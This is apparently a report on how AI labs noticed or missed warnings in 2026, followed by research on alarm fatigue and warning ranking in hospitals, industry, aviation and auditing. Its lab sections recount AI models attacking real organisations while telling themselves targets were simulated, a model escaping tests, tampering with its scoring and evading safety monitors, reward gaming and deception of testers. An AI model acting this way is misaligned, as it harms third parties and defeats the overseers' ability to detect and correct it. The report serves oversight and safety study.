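Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a republished New York Times report, describes an earlier warning that did reach top executives. Two employees emailed them months before the breach, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed.

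The Times saw the messages, so this account does not rest only on the employees' memory. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to a Chinese summary of the Times report (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*).

The emails were a warning about OpenAI's practices, not a test result, and nothing suggests that the executives overlooked them among other material. If the Times is right, the executives understood the concern and put the schedule first, so a shorter report or a better-ranked list of flags would not have helped.

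### GPT-4o: good scores and an uneasy feeling

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, hands-on sessions with expert testers and a trial with a small number of users. The test scores generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the new version, but some of the expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

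OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back because of those impressions alone. It went ahead and completed the release on April 25. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them, and it also endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it began withdrawing the update the next day. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision.

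The warning did reach the people making the decision, but it was vague. "Slightly off" gave them nothing specific to check, and some testers were thinking mainly about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but the company had no test for it in its release process, so the good scores provided very little information about the fault that mattered.

The result of the user trial was clearly no reason to discount the testers' warnings. People often like flattery, at least at first, so a flattering model is at least as likely to do well in such a trial as an honest one. OpenAI was nevertheless reassured by the trial and gave the users' positive response as its reason for going ahead.

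This case partly supports the claim, because good results on other subjects made an awkward result easier to set aside, much as the minor side effects in the drug advertisements made the serious ones seem milder. But it also partly contradicts the claim, because one more test, aimed at sycophancy, would probably have given OpenAI a number to compare with the previous version, rather than just the testers' opinion that the model was "slightly off". That opinion was so mild that OpenAI might have released the update even if it had had no scores at all.

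### Anthropic: seven runs that nobody had read

Anthropic found its own break-ins only because OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face incident. The dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a later Anthropic analysis, which added the fourth incident.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew what | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| January | Nobody knew that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's systems during a test | Nothing |
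| From April | Nobody knew that three more Claude models had attacked real organisations, in six test runs | Nothing |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its own incident | Prepared to search its old test records |
| July 23–24 | Staff found records of tests in which Claude had reached the internet, then identified three incidents | Stopped all cybersecurity tests on the first day |
| July 27–30 | Anthropic told its testing partner, contacted the affected organisations and informed the public | Continued the investigation |
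| August | Staff found the fourth incident while gathering records for METR | Widened the search |

All seven runs took place in tests built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access, and neither company knew. The companies were like reviewers who each rely on the other to check a finding, except that they were relying on each other for a safeguard. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed the intrusions either.

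The logs already contained the evidence, often in plain words. In all four runs of one test, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system belonged to a real company, but it carried on. Early in another run, Mythos 5 reasoned that what it was about to do would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that the internet wasn't real. A person who read either record would probably have raised the alarm.

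Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. It has not published the size of the sample. If it was a random 10 percent, the chance of including at least one of the six runs that Anthropic found in July would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 percent. The chance of including all three incidents would be about 0.3 percent, because two of them each happened in a single run. With a 1 percent sample, the chance of including any of the six runs would fall to 6 percent. The automated review could also miss an incident in a run that was sampled.

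#### Searching 481 million records

In July, Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them, about one in 23,500, contained an attack on a real organisation. Anthropic had used AI agents to decide which records to examine, and the search missed the January incident because the agents overlooked a set of records from runs that also had internet access.

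Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including training runs and tests that had nothing to do with hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million records, or about 2 percent, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or greater severity.

One person spending two minutes on each record would need about 150 working years to read 9.2 million records. Nearly all the flags were false alarms in the sense used here, but they did not hide the four incidents, because the second stage could check every flag. This is a real example of the earlier point that a huge number of flags does little harm when something can sort them well.

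Finding four incidents out of four does not rule out a rather poor detection rate, however, because a search that catches only 47 percent of incidents would still catch all four about 5 percent of the time. Anthropic also had the advantage of knowing by then what such an incident looked like, which it can't have had before July.

Another test gives some reason for caution about using models to review models. Anthropic checked whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught them. Those that read a model's reasoning afterwards caught all but the Mythos 5 incident, which they missed because they too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

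#### Tests that did not exist

Nobody at Anthropic had received a warning about these incidents, so there was none to dismiss. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Earlier system cards had included milder forms of the same behaviour.

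In these incidents, *d*, the chance that a test produces the decisive result at all, was too low, and the obvious remedy was more testing and monitoring. The incidents are therefore evidence against the view that labs should worry mainly about having too many tests.

However, the tests themselves did damage. Every one of these attacks, including the one on Hugging Face, happened during a test meant to measure whether a model was dangerous. Sagan warned that an added safeguard can cause the accident it should prevent, and these tests come close to being an example. At a rate of about one dangerous run in 23,500, doubling the number of runs would double the expected number of attacks unless the lab also improved how it contained them. That is a reason to run such tests more safely, but it doesn't suggest that some test results make others harder to notice.

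### The flags that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed

The closest thing to alarm fatigue in these accounts involves training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. Anthropic uses software to flag environments that are broken or reward cheating, and people then decide what to do about each flag.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in the spring, staff were creating environments faster than ever, and faster than the company could check them. A person had to judge every flagged environment, and faults began to appear faster than Anthropic could filter or fix them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

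The reviewers had many flags, some of them false, and rejected some of the true ones, roughly as the cry-wolf experiments would predict. Anthropic says it is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to make the flags more precise. The plan to improve precision suggests that false flags were fairly common. If so, more precise flags would support the stricter criteria by giving reviewers a good reason to take each flag more seriously.

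But Anthropic does not say how many flags there were, how many the reviewers dismissed or how many of those dismissals were wrong. It also does not explain the wrong dismissals. The reviewers may have learned to distrust the flags, or they may have trusted them but had too little time to check each one. The fault may also have been hard to see, because a loophole in a complicated task is often obvious only after a model has used it. To separate these explanations, one could compare how often the same reviewers wrongly dismissed flags in busy and quiet weeks, and after runs of false or true flags.

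The consequences are a little easier to judge. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems, and tampered with how its trainers scored it. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

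The experiment used eighty bad environments at once, which is much heavier exposure than a few slipping through among many good ones, so it does not measure the harm from the dismissed flags. It does show that a flag on a training environment can be a serious warning even when it looks like routine maintenance. Anthropic suspects that gaps in its checks of training environments contributed to its July incidents, but it found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

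The software also failed to flag some flawed environments, so reviewers had no warning to dismiss. The same happened with some of the computer-use environments that Anthropic described in its September system card, and even the most patient reviewer could not have caught those.

### Sorting the misses

The table matches each warning with the closest of the five ways of losing one.

| Warning | Who had it | Closest match | Does it support the claim? |
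|---|---|---|---|
| Sighting of the message board, late May | An OpenAI team | Not passed up | Unclear |
| Alert of June 27 | OpenAI's on-call staff | Not passed up | Unclear without alert figures |
| Emails about monitoring | OpenAI's executives | None, since the executives had the warning | No |
| Testers' unease about GPT-4o | The people deciding on its release | Pooled with good results | Partly |
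| Anthropic's seven test runs | Nobody | None, since nobody had read the records | No, they point to too little monitoring |
| Flags on training environments | Anthropic's reviewers | Discounted after false alarms, or too much to read | Yes |

This report classes the two OpenAI sightings as "not passed up" based on the company's statement that its leaders were unaware in July, but the team in May may have told somebody who then did nothing. The fifth way was also described as people understanding a finding and keeping it to themselves, whereas the staff on June 27 may have understood the facts but not what they meant. Fear of speaking up is a possible cause, but nothing in OpenAI's account points to it.

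More tests could still have contributed indirectly. A company that runs more cybersecurity tests will get more alerts from them, and on-call staff will more often find that the explanation is harmless. With enough of these alerts, staff will assume by default that an alert is only a test. OpenAI has the data that would settle whether this happened, namely how many such alerts there were before June 27 and what staff did about them.

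METR had also given a general warning in May 2026, when it published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents had acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI was one of four companies that gave METR information for the report. A long list of incidents without serious harm could make staff more alert to the next one or make it look normal, as foam strikes came to look normal at NASA. The accounts of June 27 don't show which happened.

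### Warnings that changed a decision

In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos Preview, which was still in training, had started to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding many disclaimers to earn a reward intended for honesty. Staff treated these as signs that the model was learning to please the scoring system and went back to a version from before the behaviour appeared, discarding three days of training. They also changed the training environments so that the model would not learn the same habits again.

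None of this was dramatic, and a busy reviewer could easily have called it a quirk of style. It probably helped that the people who saw it were close to the people who could act. Going back three days in the middle of training was also a fairly easy decision compared with cancelling a launch that customers were expecting.

Two months later, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month because of a combination of problems. Reviewers were falling behind, and staff had discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and fixed each one before returning it to training.

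The freeze is a counterexample to the idea that a large number of flags only makes people less attentive. In this case, somebody with authority recognized the number of flags as a warning that the checking system could not keep up. But individual flags were being dismissed at the same time, so the same backlog both hid individual faults and drew attention to the overall problem.

In the same month, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, giving it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. This shows that a lab can act on a warning even when doing so seriously disrupts its product work, though the jump in ability was hard to overlook, as it was with OpenAI's Astra.

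In 2025, outside testers at Apollo Research found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 deceived people so often when deception was useful to it that they advised Anthropic not to release it inside or outside the company. Anthropic reported this in its Claude 4 system card. Anthropic did not release that version, and made changes before releasing a later one.

How much difference the advice made is debatable. Anthropic said it had seen similar problems and believed its fixes had dealt with them, but it had not rerun Apollo's tests on the final model. The early version may never have been a serious candidate for release. Still, advice not to release a model is harder to weaken in a summary than a score is, because the summary would have to leave out the conclusion.

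An accident at OpenAI prompted the fastest response. Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, Anthropic had stopped its cybersecurity tests and was searching its own records. The January incident had been in those records for about six months. Anthropic needed a reason to look for it, rather than a better-ranked list of findings.

OpenAI's own response to the July 19 alert was also much firmer than its response on June 27. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring itself. By then the company had been through the July 5 outage, and Hugging Face had announced its breach, although OpenAI says it had not yet connected the breach with its own tests. Similarly, nurses responded faster to patients whose earlier alarms had been real.

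Comparing the number of these cases with the number of misses would not give an estimate of *q*, because warnings that staff dismissed without harm rarely become public. Accident inquiries can't give one for the same reason. Companies also choose which of their good decisions to describe, so minor successes are missing too.

### Who wrote these accounts

Nearly everything known about who saw which warning comes from the companies that missed them. OpenAI provided its own timeline and the account of the GPT-4o release, and Anthropic reported its own incidents and dismissed flags. Both disclosures are more believable because they embarrass the companies, but it is harder to assess what the companies left out. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. Legal risk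 may also have affected the report's wording, since Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident the week it published the report, according to Axios.

Outside researchers investigated the attack on Hugging Face, but not the handling of the warnings. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. OpenAI set the period they could examine as June 26 to July 13, which excluded the events in May. Nearly all the records dated from July 7 or later.

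*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a Redwood researcher's short summary of the work, lists other topics that were out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well it had investigated the incident. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. So no outsider has confirmed why the on-call staff let the test continue, or what the leaders knew on July 7.

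OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR wrote that it had noted any omissions that mattered to its conclusions. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also admitted worrying that treating companies harshly might discourage them from inviting outsiders in. It said this worry affected some of its wording but not its conclusions.

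These investigators had more to read than they could manage, even though they knew which days mattered and what had gone wrong, which is more than anyone on call in June could have known. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and the individual records were extremely long, so METR gave much of the reading to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

Anthropic has agreed to broader terms for its own incidents. METR has at least eight weeks, access to records from outside the period of the attacks, and permission to hear confidential information from employees. These terms matter because Anthropic revised its first explanation. In July, it wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied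 so heavily on what they said they believed.

METR has asked labs to let independent investigators run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. That access suits METR's main questions, which are how a model misbehaved and what in its training caused it. To learn how staff missed a warning, an investigator would also need the alert logs from the weeks before the incident, including the alerts that staff closed, and the messages between teams, to see whether one team told another.

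## Trials of ways to make important warnings stand out

The labs' accounts describe missed warnings but do not test any remedy. People who run hospitals, chemical plants, aircraft and audits have tried for decades to make important warnings stand out, mainly by removing unimportant ones, ranking warnings, or listing a few prominently. Hospitals have tested some of these methods in controlled trials, but the rules for control rooms and cockpits rest much more on engineering judgement.

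### Fewer alarms in hospitals

The easiest way to reduce alarms is to change the limit at which they sound. *Influence of pulse oximeter lower alarm limit on the incidence of hypoxaemia* (Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman, 1997) reports a trial of this in 647 patients recovering from surgery. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to a monitor that sounded when blood oxygen fell to 90 percent or one that sounded only at 85 percent.

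Setting the alarm to sound at a lower oxygen level cut the number of alarms from 1,007 to 395. But 20 percent of patients with the lower setting had oxygen levels of 90 percent or less for over a minute, compared with 11 percent of patients with the higher setting. Six percent of patients with the lower setting spent over a minute at 85 percent or less, compared with 2 percent of the others, although both kinds of monitor would have sounded by then. The earlier alarm had presumably let staff act before oxygen fell that far.

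Lowering the limit removed roughly 390 true alarms along with 220 false ones, so the share of alarms that were false fell only from about 33 percent to 28 percent. Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman calculated that keeping the higher limit but waiting 15 seconds before sounding the alarm would have cut alarms by about as much, because many dips were brief. They did not test the delay on patients, and it would also have delayed the alarm for a sudden, severe drop.

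Boston Medical Center had a better result when it changed the heart rate and rhythm alarms on a cardiology ward. The number of these alarms fell by 89 percent, according to ECRI. Linson (2014) explains in *How to Combat Alarm Fatigue* that only "warning" alarms, which ranked below "crisis" alarms, had sounded before life-threatening heart rhythms. The hospital raised these warnings to crisis alarms, which require immediate action, and nurses adjusted the alarm limits to suit each patient.

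The *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* reports that adverse events did not increase. However, the pilot lasted only six weeks on one ward, which is too short to detect a small rise in rare deaths. The hospital also changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from fewer alarms and how much from ranking the dangerous ones higher.

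Most of the research has these weaknesses. The review found only eight studies of ways to reduce alarms, two of which were experiments. In a more recent review, *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) were still uncertain which methods work best and whether the improvements last.

Some hospitals have cut alarms without any apparent harm. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes a unit that used new limits, short delays and a more sensitive sensor to cut self-resolving oxygen alarms by 64 percent. In a trial at a children's hospital, staff on four units regularly discussed the patients with the most alarms. Those patients' alarms fell by 97 a day more than other patients' did, though unusually high counts tend to fall anyway. Overall, the units had no fewer alarms than four comparison units, because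 staff discussed less than one patient per unit per day.

#### Whether staff respond better to the alarms that remain

Fewer alarms would help most if staff then paid more attention to the important ones. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) tested whether they do, with 30 nurses and nursing assistants in a simulated ward. Half received 18 alarms, eight of which needed action. The other half received the same eight and three others.

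Participants who had 18 alarms dealt with 69 percent of them, or about 12. Those who had 11 dealt with 87 percent, or nine or ten, and made fewer mistakes. The second group dealt with fewer alarms in total, and the percentages don't show whether it dealt with more of the eight that mattered.

A study in an Iranian intensive care unit has a similar problem. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021) observed 60 nurses before and after training. False alarms fell by 54 percent, and the share of alarms that got an effective response rose from 39 to 47 percent. But the number of effective responses fell from 270 to 245, while the number of true alarms nearly doubled. The study had no comparison group, so differences in patients or monitor settings between the two periods may explain these changes.

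A modest reduction in alarms may not change how nurses feel or work. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service* reports that one intensive care unit cut the alarms it targeted by 24 percent and gave nurses extra training, but neither their reported fatigue nor their handling of alarms improved.

#### Deciding in advance how much harm is acceptable

*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most careful trials of removing alarms. These alarms sound when a patient who might fall gets out of a bed or chair. Before the trial, managers and clinicians voted that the alarms would have to prevent at least two falls per 1,000 bed days to justify their cost. Eighteen Australian wards then cut back on the alarms or stopped using them, at randomly chosen times.

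Wards that cut back on alarms had an estimated 0.22 more falls per 1,000 bed days, with an upper limit just below two. For wards told to stop using them, the estimate was 0.90 and the upper limit 3.68, so the trial could not rule out an unacceptable increase. Staff could still use an alarm if they thought a patient needed one, and wards met their targets in only 51 of 90 monthly checks. The trial therefore supports using these alarms more selectively, but is weaker evidence about removing them.

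### Ranked alerts for dangerous drug combinations

Ranking keeps the less important warnings but makes them less prominent. Hospitals have tested this most thoroughly with software that alerts doctors when they prescribe two drugs that interact badly. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two hospitals that used the same service to identify interactions. One hospital displayed alerts differently according to severity, and the other displayed them all the same way.

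At the hospital that ranked alerts by severity, the software did not let doctors override the most severe ones, a design called a hard stop. Doctors there accepted all of these alerts, compared with 34 percent at the hospital without ranks, but because of the hard stop this does not show that they paid more attention. The moderately severe alerts are more informative because doctors could override them at both hospitals. Doctors accepted 29 percent of these with ranks and 10 percent without.

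The ranks alone may not explain even this difference. The hospitals could have differed in other ways, and a slide about the comparison, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, suggests that doctors at the hospital with ranked alerts were less tired of alerts because fewer alerts interrupted their work.

Later changes at two other sites help to separate the effect of ranks from the effect of volume. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its software in 2015. The old system blocked the most severe drug combinations, interrupted doctors for moderate ones and displayed alerts for the mildest without interrupting. The new system interrupted doctors for all three and distinguished the ranks only by colour, icon and label. Nine months later, the hospital switched off the mildest alerts. Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore had never displayed the mildest alerts, and in 2014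 it switched off the middle rank as well.

| Change | Number of interrupting alerts | Severe alerts accepted | Moderate alerts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigham weakened its ranks | Rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders | Fell from 100% to 8.4% | Fell from 29.3% to 7.5% |
| Brigham switched off the mildest alerts | Fell by about half | Rose from 9.1% to 12.7% | Rose from 6.9% to 9.2% |
| Bayview switched off the middle tier | Fell from 19,217 to 4,461* | 3.9% afterwards; 2.1% for both tiers before | None left |

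*Interaction alerts that appeared alone, over five months.

Doctors at Brigham became less likely to accept alerts even for the same drug pairs, so added trivial alerts were not the only cause of the drop. Halving the number of alerts then recovered little of the loss. The researchers suspected that the weaker ranking and the timing of the alerts mattered more than their number. The old system warned doctors as soon as they chose a drug, while the new one warned them only when they were signing the order and let them dismiss several alerts with one click.

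The gain at Bayview may not reflect any change in doctors' behaviour. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) compared the acceptance rate for severe alerts after the change with the rate for severe and moderate alerts combined before it. If doctors had always accepted 3.9 percent of severe alerts and 1.5 percent of moderate ones, and the number of severe alerts had stayed about the same, the overall rate would have risen from 2.1 to 3.9 percent without anyone becoming more attentive. Doctors did not become more responsive to other kinds of alert either. Acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4 to 17.9 percent, and acceptance of alerts about duplicate prescriptions stayed the same.

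A high rank also stands out less if too many alerts receive it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that one hospital's software had ranked "very severe" over about three years. Doctors overrode 88 percent of them. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2 percent of the overrides they reviewed, so the doctors were usually right to reject the software's ranking. One combination of blood thinners produced half of the alerts, so correcting a single rule could have made the top rank much more meaningful.

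#### Warnings that are hard to override

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert that was almost a hard stop in a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians. The alert warned against combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can make it dangerously strong. Clinicians who saw the alert dropped the order in 57 percent of cases, compared with 13.5 percent in the control group.

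That is about 85 more dropped orders than the control group's rate would have produced from the same 194 alerts. However, four patients who needed a drug immediately received it late. The university's review board ended the trial after six months because of these delays, although none of the four came to harm, according to Penn Medicine. The trial did not establish how many of the dropped orders would have injured someone, so it does not show whether the benefits outweighed the delays.

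This is the best evidence here that a warning can change what people do, but the hard stop worked by changing the default, so that a clinician who did nothing would no longer get the prescription. A warning that only drew attention might have achieved much less.

### Alarm limits for control rooms and cockpits

The Milford Haven explosion, in which operators faced more alarms than they could consider, helped prompt EEMUA 191, a British guide to alarm systems. A trade association for companies that run industrial plants first published it in 1999. The International Society of Automation published ISA-18.2, an American standard based on similar ideas, in 2009.

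Under both, a signal should be an alarm only if the operator must act on it in time to make a difference. Engineers review each proposed alarm and record its likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it and the correct response. If they can't name a response, they remove the alarm, though the system may still log the event.

The documents also give targets for how many alarms an operator should receive, usually an average of about one every ten minutes. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood. About 5 percent of alarms should have the highest priority, 15 percent a medium one and 80 percent the lowest. At those rates, an operator on a 12-hour shift would get about 72 alarms, three or four of them top priority.

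These figures come mainly from experience in working plants and from asking operators what they can manage. A trial that assigned refineries to different limits and counted explosions would be impractical because explosions are so rare. The targets, including one alarm every ten minutes, are reasonable guesses about how many alarms operators can handle, not measured boundaries between safety and danger.

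Requiring a known response removes a lot of clutter, but it can also exclude a strange reading that nobody yet understands, which is a more serious drawback. The rule would exclude the three server runs at the invented lab, where the right response was to find out what the runs meant, unless "investigate before the deadline" counted as a response.

#### Ranking by how soon the crew must act

The American regulation for alerts on large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1322, ranks them at three levels. A warning requires the crew to notice and respond immediately. A caution requires them to notice immediately, but they can respond later. An advisory requires them to be aware of it and may require a later response.

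A flight-deck regulation requires warnings to be red and cautions to be amber or yellow, and both must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. It limits other uses of these colours on the flight deck so that red continues to signal a warning. It also requires designers to minimise false and nuisance alerts.

The ranks of cockpit alerts depend on how quickly the crew must act, not on how certain the problem is or how much damage it could eventually do. This suits pilots, who may have seconds to respond. A committee with several days to read a report needs a different ranking, because the report's most important finding may not be the most urgent.

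Regulators and manufacturers have used accident investigations, simulator studies and pilots' opinions to design cockpit alerts. The cockpit rules therefore have somewhat more experimental support than the control-room targets. This evidence does not show how many accidents the three ranks of alert have prevented, and aircraft became safer for many other reasons over the same decades.

### Naming the few matters that need attention

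Auditors have tried to direct readers' attention within long documents. An auditor checks a company's accounts and publishes a report on whether they give a fair picture. For decades these reports consisted mostly of standard wording. International rules now require auditors of listed companies to describe the "key audit matters", the matters they judged most significant in the audit. American auditors must similarly report "critical audit matters".

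In one experiment, researchers tracked the eyes of accounting students as they read a company's accounts and an audit report that named zero, one or three key matters. Students whose report named key matters found the related information in the accounts sooner and paid relatively more attention to it. But when the report named three, they paid less attention to the rest of the accounts.

A later experiment, *When do investors value key audit matters* (2021), also found that the new section drew investors' attention away from the audit report's core messages. The section made the audit seem more valuable and credible only when the auditor was not one of the four largest firms. People thought highly of those four firms' audits with or without the section.

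Clear wording doesn't help every reader equally. In *The joint effect of investors' trait scepticism and the familiarity and readability*, making key audit matters easier to read helped the less sceptical investors when the subject was unfamiliar, and the more sceptical investors when it was familiar. An executive who has read about the same risk in earlier reports may therefore need a different kind of warning from one who is new to it.

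It is unclear whether any of this leads to better decisions. Küster (2025), in *The informational content of key audit matters*, describes mixed results from research on how stock markets react to these disclosures. Market reactions are a demanding test because investors may already know about the problems an auditor names. Findings are also mixed on whether audits themselves have improved.

The requirement has had side effects too. EAA's *The consequences of disclosing key audit matters (KAMs)* reports that audits have become slower and more expensive. Experiments suggest that auditors may be less sceptical when they can disclose a key matter, perhaps because describing a doubt feels like dealing with it. Managers who expect a disclosure may also change how much they tell the auditor, and not always for the better, since a prominent list of problems gives people a reason to keep their own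 off it.

### When disclosure hides a fact

Courts have considered what happens when companies disclose too much. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a shareholder complained that a company had left facts out of the document it sent shareholders before a vote on selling its assets. A lower court had ruled that companies must disclose anything a reasonable shareholder might consider important.

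The US Supreme Court chose a stricter test, under which a fact is material only if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. It worried that managers afraid of being sued would otherwise "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The Court had no experiment to support this prediction, but the incentive it described is plausible, because managers can get into trouble for leaving something out but rarely for including too much.

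Even with a higher threshold for disclosure, a company can still hide a fact that meets it. American courts have therefore developed the "buried facts" doctrine, under which a disclosure can be inadequate if the company conceals the fact in a long document or scatters the pieces so that a reasonable reader would miss their combined meaning. This is the closest legal counterpart to the complaint about page 41.

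The doctrine is still a limited remedy. It protects investors, and courts apply it after investors have made their decision. It does not require companies to put every unwelcome fact on the first page, and stating a fact clearly where readers would expect it usually counts as disclosure. There is also no good evidence on how often fear of such a lawsuit makes companies write clearer documents.

### What happens to the warnings that rank low

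All these methods can make other warnings easier to miss. How much harm this does depends on how people handle the warnings that aren't ranked highest.

Suppose reviewers have time to read 100 of 200 findings, so each finding has a 50 percent chance of being read. If someone puts ten findings in a top rank and the reviewers read nine of them, they still have time for 91 of the other 190, or 48 percent. A decisive finding ranked low by mistake is then almost as likely to be read as it was without the ranking. The ranking helps as long as it identifies decisive findings better than chance.

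But reviewers may stop reading when they reach the low-ranked findings. If they read 90 percent of the top-ranked findings and only 10 percent of the rest, ranking makes them more likely to read the decisive finding only if that finding has more than a 50 percent chance of being ranked at the top. The experiments on audit reports show that readers' attention shifts away from items that aren't named, but not how large that shift would be in a long review that ends in a serious decision.

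Switching a warning off is riskier than ranking it low, because nobody can come across it later and mistakes in the ranking become harder to discover. Boston Medical Center could see that it had ranked some alarms too low because they had still sounded before real emergencies. If the hospital had switched those alarms off, its staff would have had much less reason to rank them higher.

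## A procedure for ranking and escalating findings at a lab

After the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic changed how alerts reach their staff and what happens if nobody responds in time. Most of the new rules cover models that misbehave during training or testing. A lab could extend them to results that are relevant to releasing a model, but much of how that would work is inferred and untested.

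### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes monitoring in stages. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything worrying to slower, more thorough AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. The worst alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after the monitors detect it. In July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to begin stopping its tests.

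On June 27, on-call staff needed a reason to stop the test. The new rule reverses that default. Tracing the alert to a hacking test would not be enough to let the test continue, because that explained the activity without showing it was harmless. But the rule applies only to the worst alerts, and it is unclear whether an alert about agents scanning an internal network would have ranked that high.

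Other parts of the plan were unfinished in August. OpenAI was still developing severity-based triggers, which would define which behaviours staff must escalate and how to respond to each. It also promised to specify who can pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. It was working on software that would end a test if the people the software paged did not answer.

OpenAI has since reported progress on stopping runs. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), each research job must get permission before the model produces more text, and the delay arises because the system briefly stores recent permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, it refuses all requests. Monitors can also pause a job themselves.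 According to a Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

In September, OpenAI also set deadlines for telling the public about suspected misalignment. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI then has six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure and 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, mostly those involving other companies, can take longer. Employees who think a case should be public but are overruled can go to senior leadership. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from later that month, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement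 learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards. OpenAI was still writing the framework for this.

Anthropic's main change is a new classifier that acts automatically when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets online. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic built a similar classifier for training, modified so that training would not teach the model to evade it. At the end of August, the company was also tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, though it did not publish them. Anthropic has since said that it is setting up a regular process, with clear criteria, for publishing what it learns about misalignment.

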